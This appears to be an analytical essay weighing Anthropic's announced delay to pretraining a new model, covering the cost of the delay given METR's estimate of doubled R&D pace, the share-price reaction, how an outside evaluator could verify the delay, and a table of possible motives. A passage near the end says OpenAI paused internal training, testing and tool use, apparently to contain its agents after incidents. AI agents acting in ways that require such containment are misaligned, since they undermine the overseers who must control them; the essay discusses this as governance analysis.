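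The rule probably slows Anthropic very little, because its researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose that with the old model they make progress at twice the historical rate, and that the new one would raise this to 2.2 times. Over 14 days they would lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of progress at the historical rate, which they could make up in about 1.3 days with the new model. A 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's proposal to Congress, would take about eight days to make up on the same assumptions. The setback would be larger if new models brought larger gains, which is also when a wait would be most useful.

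The waits could still add up. The three unreleased models finished training about six weeks apart. If each of them advanced the frontier, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about a third of the time.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work is capability research and which is exempt safety work, and that it has not said anyone will check the 14-day period or publish a log. The distinction is not obvious, because a researcher who uses a new model to make training more stable might improve both safety and capability. The rule's effect depends on how Anthropic classifies such work.

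### What six weeks is worth at Anthropic's pace

The best outside evidence about Anthropic's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

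METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

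A company working at double its old pace would lose twelve weeks of progress at the old pace if it stopped completely for six weeks. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the loss would be between about 8 and 18 weeks. These figures overstate the loss from the real delay, because only one training run is delayed and the AI assistants behind most of the acceleration are still available for all other work.

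The same arithmetic limits the delay's safety benefit. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, Anthropic's average pace over that year would fall only from 2 to about 1.77 times its pace before October 2025.

How much a pause weakens Anthropic's competitive position depends on how fast its rivals move. If Anthropic stops for six weeks while a rival continues at 1.4 times the old rate, the rival gains 8.4 weeks of old-rate progress. If Anthropic then resumes at twice the old rate, it recovers 0.6 weeks of progress every week and needs 14 weeks to restore its former advantage. If the rival is as fast as Anthropic, Anthropic does not recover that advantage unless the rival also slows down. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint can make rivals either slower or faster.

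There are reasons to doubt the factor of two. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's own index of test scores, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

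Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

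A developer that falls weeks behind on benchmarks may not lose a proportionate amount of sales. One daily user of Anthropic's coding agents, who writes Tech Trenches, avoided the newest model for most of the year because it followed instructions worse than older ones. One customer's experience is only weak evidence for this.

### The share-price rise

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but forced buying by index funds makes it hard to tell how much of the rise was a response to the news. The shares were already up about 7 percent that morning, when the delay made headlines, but this smaller rise doesn't show what investors thought the delay would cost either. Investors who knew about the index change could have bought early, and some may also have been reacting to the legislation proposed in the same essay.

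Five weeks earlier, investors had also read in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If investors already took this into account when the shares were listed on 19 November, they learned from the essay only that the delay would be somewhat longer.

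The share price over the following days would be more informative, because a rise caused by forced buying tends to reverse once the buying ends, while a rise caused by investors valuing the company more highly should last. Comparing the company with others that joined the indexes on the same day would help to separate the two causes. Even a lasting rise would show only that investors liked the day's news as a whole.

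### Checking a delay from outside

Outsiders cannot check how long Anthropic delays pretraining because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original start date and will not see the actual one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough.

The prospectus answers part of this objection. Anthropic listed the delay there among the risks, under legal liability, more than a month before the essay. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. But the prospectus and the essay do not fully match. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports only one reason from the prospectus, protection against theft, whereas the essay adds alignment. The two documents probably describe the same delay, but this is an inference.

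"November to January" is also vague, since it could mean anything from about five weeks to thirteen. Amodei's "at least six weeks" rules out only the shortest of these.

Even a genuine November date might have been unrealistic, because large projects often slip. Suppose half of all such training runs start six weeks late for ordinary reasons. An announced six-week safety delay would then add only three weeks, on average, to the delay that would have happened anyway. To measure the real delay, an outsider would need to know how ready the staff, data and chips were in November.

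An evaluator inside the company could find out how long a delay lasted. METR's staff were at Anthropic until 29 October, although they were there to study its pace of progress. Their agreement let Anthropic redact confidential information but let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. Under similar terms, an evaluator could record when a training run was planned to start, check that date against chip reservations, and later confirm the length of the delay without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

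Tech Trenches also finds the timing of Anthropic's warnings suspicious, because they keep appearing close to product launches and financial events. The September essay came ten days before Opus 5.5, and the November one eleven days after the stock-market listing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a similar reading of the September essay as marketing for the listing, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. However, an essay published on a random date would probably have looked well timed too. Between 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and listed its shares, and 66 of those 80 days fell within ten days of one of these events.

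### Telling the motives apart

A developer may delay for safety, to avert restriction, because it lacks computing power, or to protect its reputation. These delays can look the same from outside, but they should leave different evidence.

| Reason for the delay | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | The delay ends when a safeguard is ready, and limits also cover use inside the company |
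| Averting restriction | The delay follows contact with officials and ends when they are satisfied |
| Scarce computing power | The company rations its other products too, and releases the model when new chips arrive |
| Reputation | The delay follows bad publicity and covers only what the public can see |

The Mythos case fits the first reason fairly well, because general release followed stronger cyber safeguards. But R&D World argues that scarce computing power probably shaped the decision too. Three days before announcing Mythos, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions through outside agent programs, and its chatbot had been unavailable for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* also asks whether talk of danger could be a cover story for a lack of computing power.

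A shortage alone would more likely have led to a high price or a waiting list than to a programme for cyber defenders. Mowshowitz adds that Apple, Microsoft and the other partners could see what Mythos did, so a false claim of danger would soon have backfired. Danger and a shortage could both explain the delay. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers in the spring, it gave up less revenue by waiting than its lead over rivals suggests.

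OpenAI's pauses are harder to classify, because the same incidents made its models look more dangerous and made a restriction more likely. Its September pause went beyond releases to training, testing and tool use inside the company, which suggests it wanted to contain its agents. If it had only wanted to calm officials, it could have just postponed releases, which they can see. Announcing the pause may also have helped its reputation.

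Protecting weights from theft, the only reason for delay in Anthropic's prospectus, is in the company's commercial interest as well as the public's. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of its Chinese competitors and a theft would erase that lead. A six-week delay would protect as much of the lead, on average, as it gives up if it lowered the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points. The delay would not help Anthropic stay ahead of OpenAI or Google, so a company concerned only with those two would be less willing to wait.

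Anthropic's own rules may also have contributed to the delay. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the company may have needed better security to comply with its policy. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only sometimes, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

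Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test of its motives than the announcement was. Outsiders will learn little if it begins pretraining on schedule. But if it extends the delay because its safeguards have failed its own tests, while Google and OpenAI release stronger models, a wish for good publicity would be a much weaker explanation.
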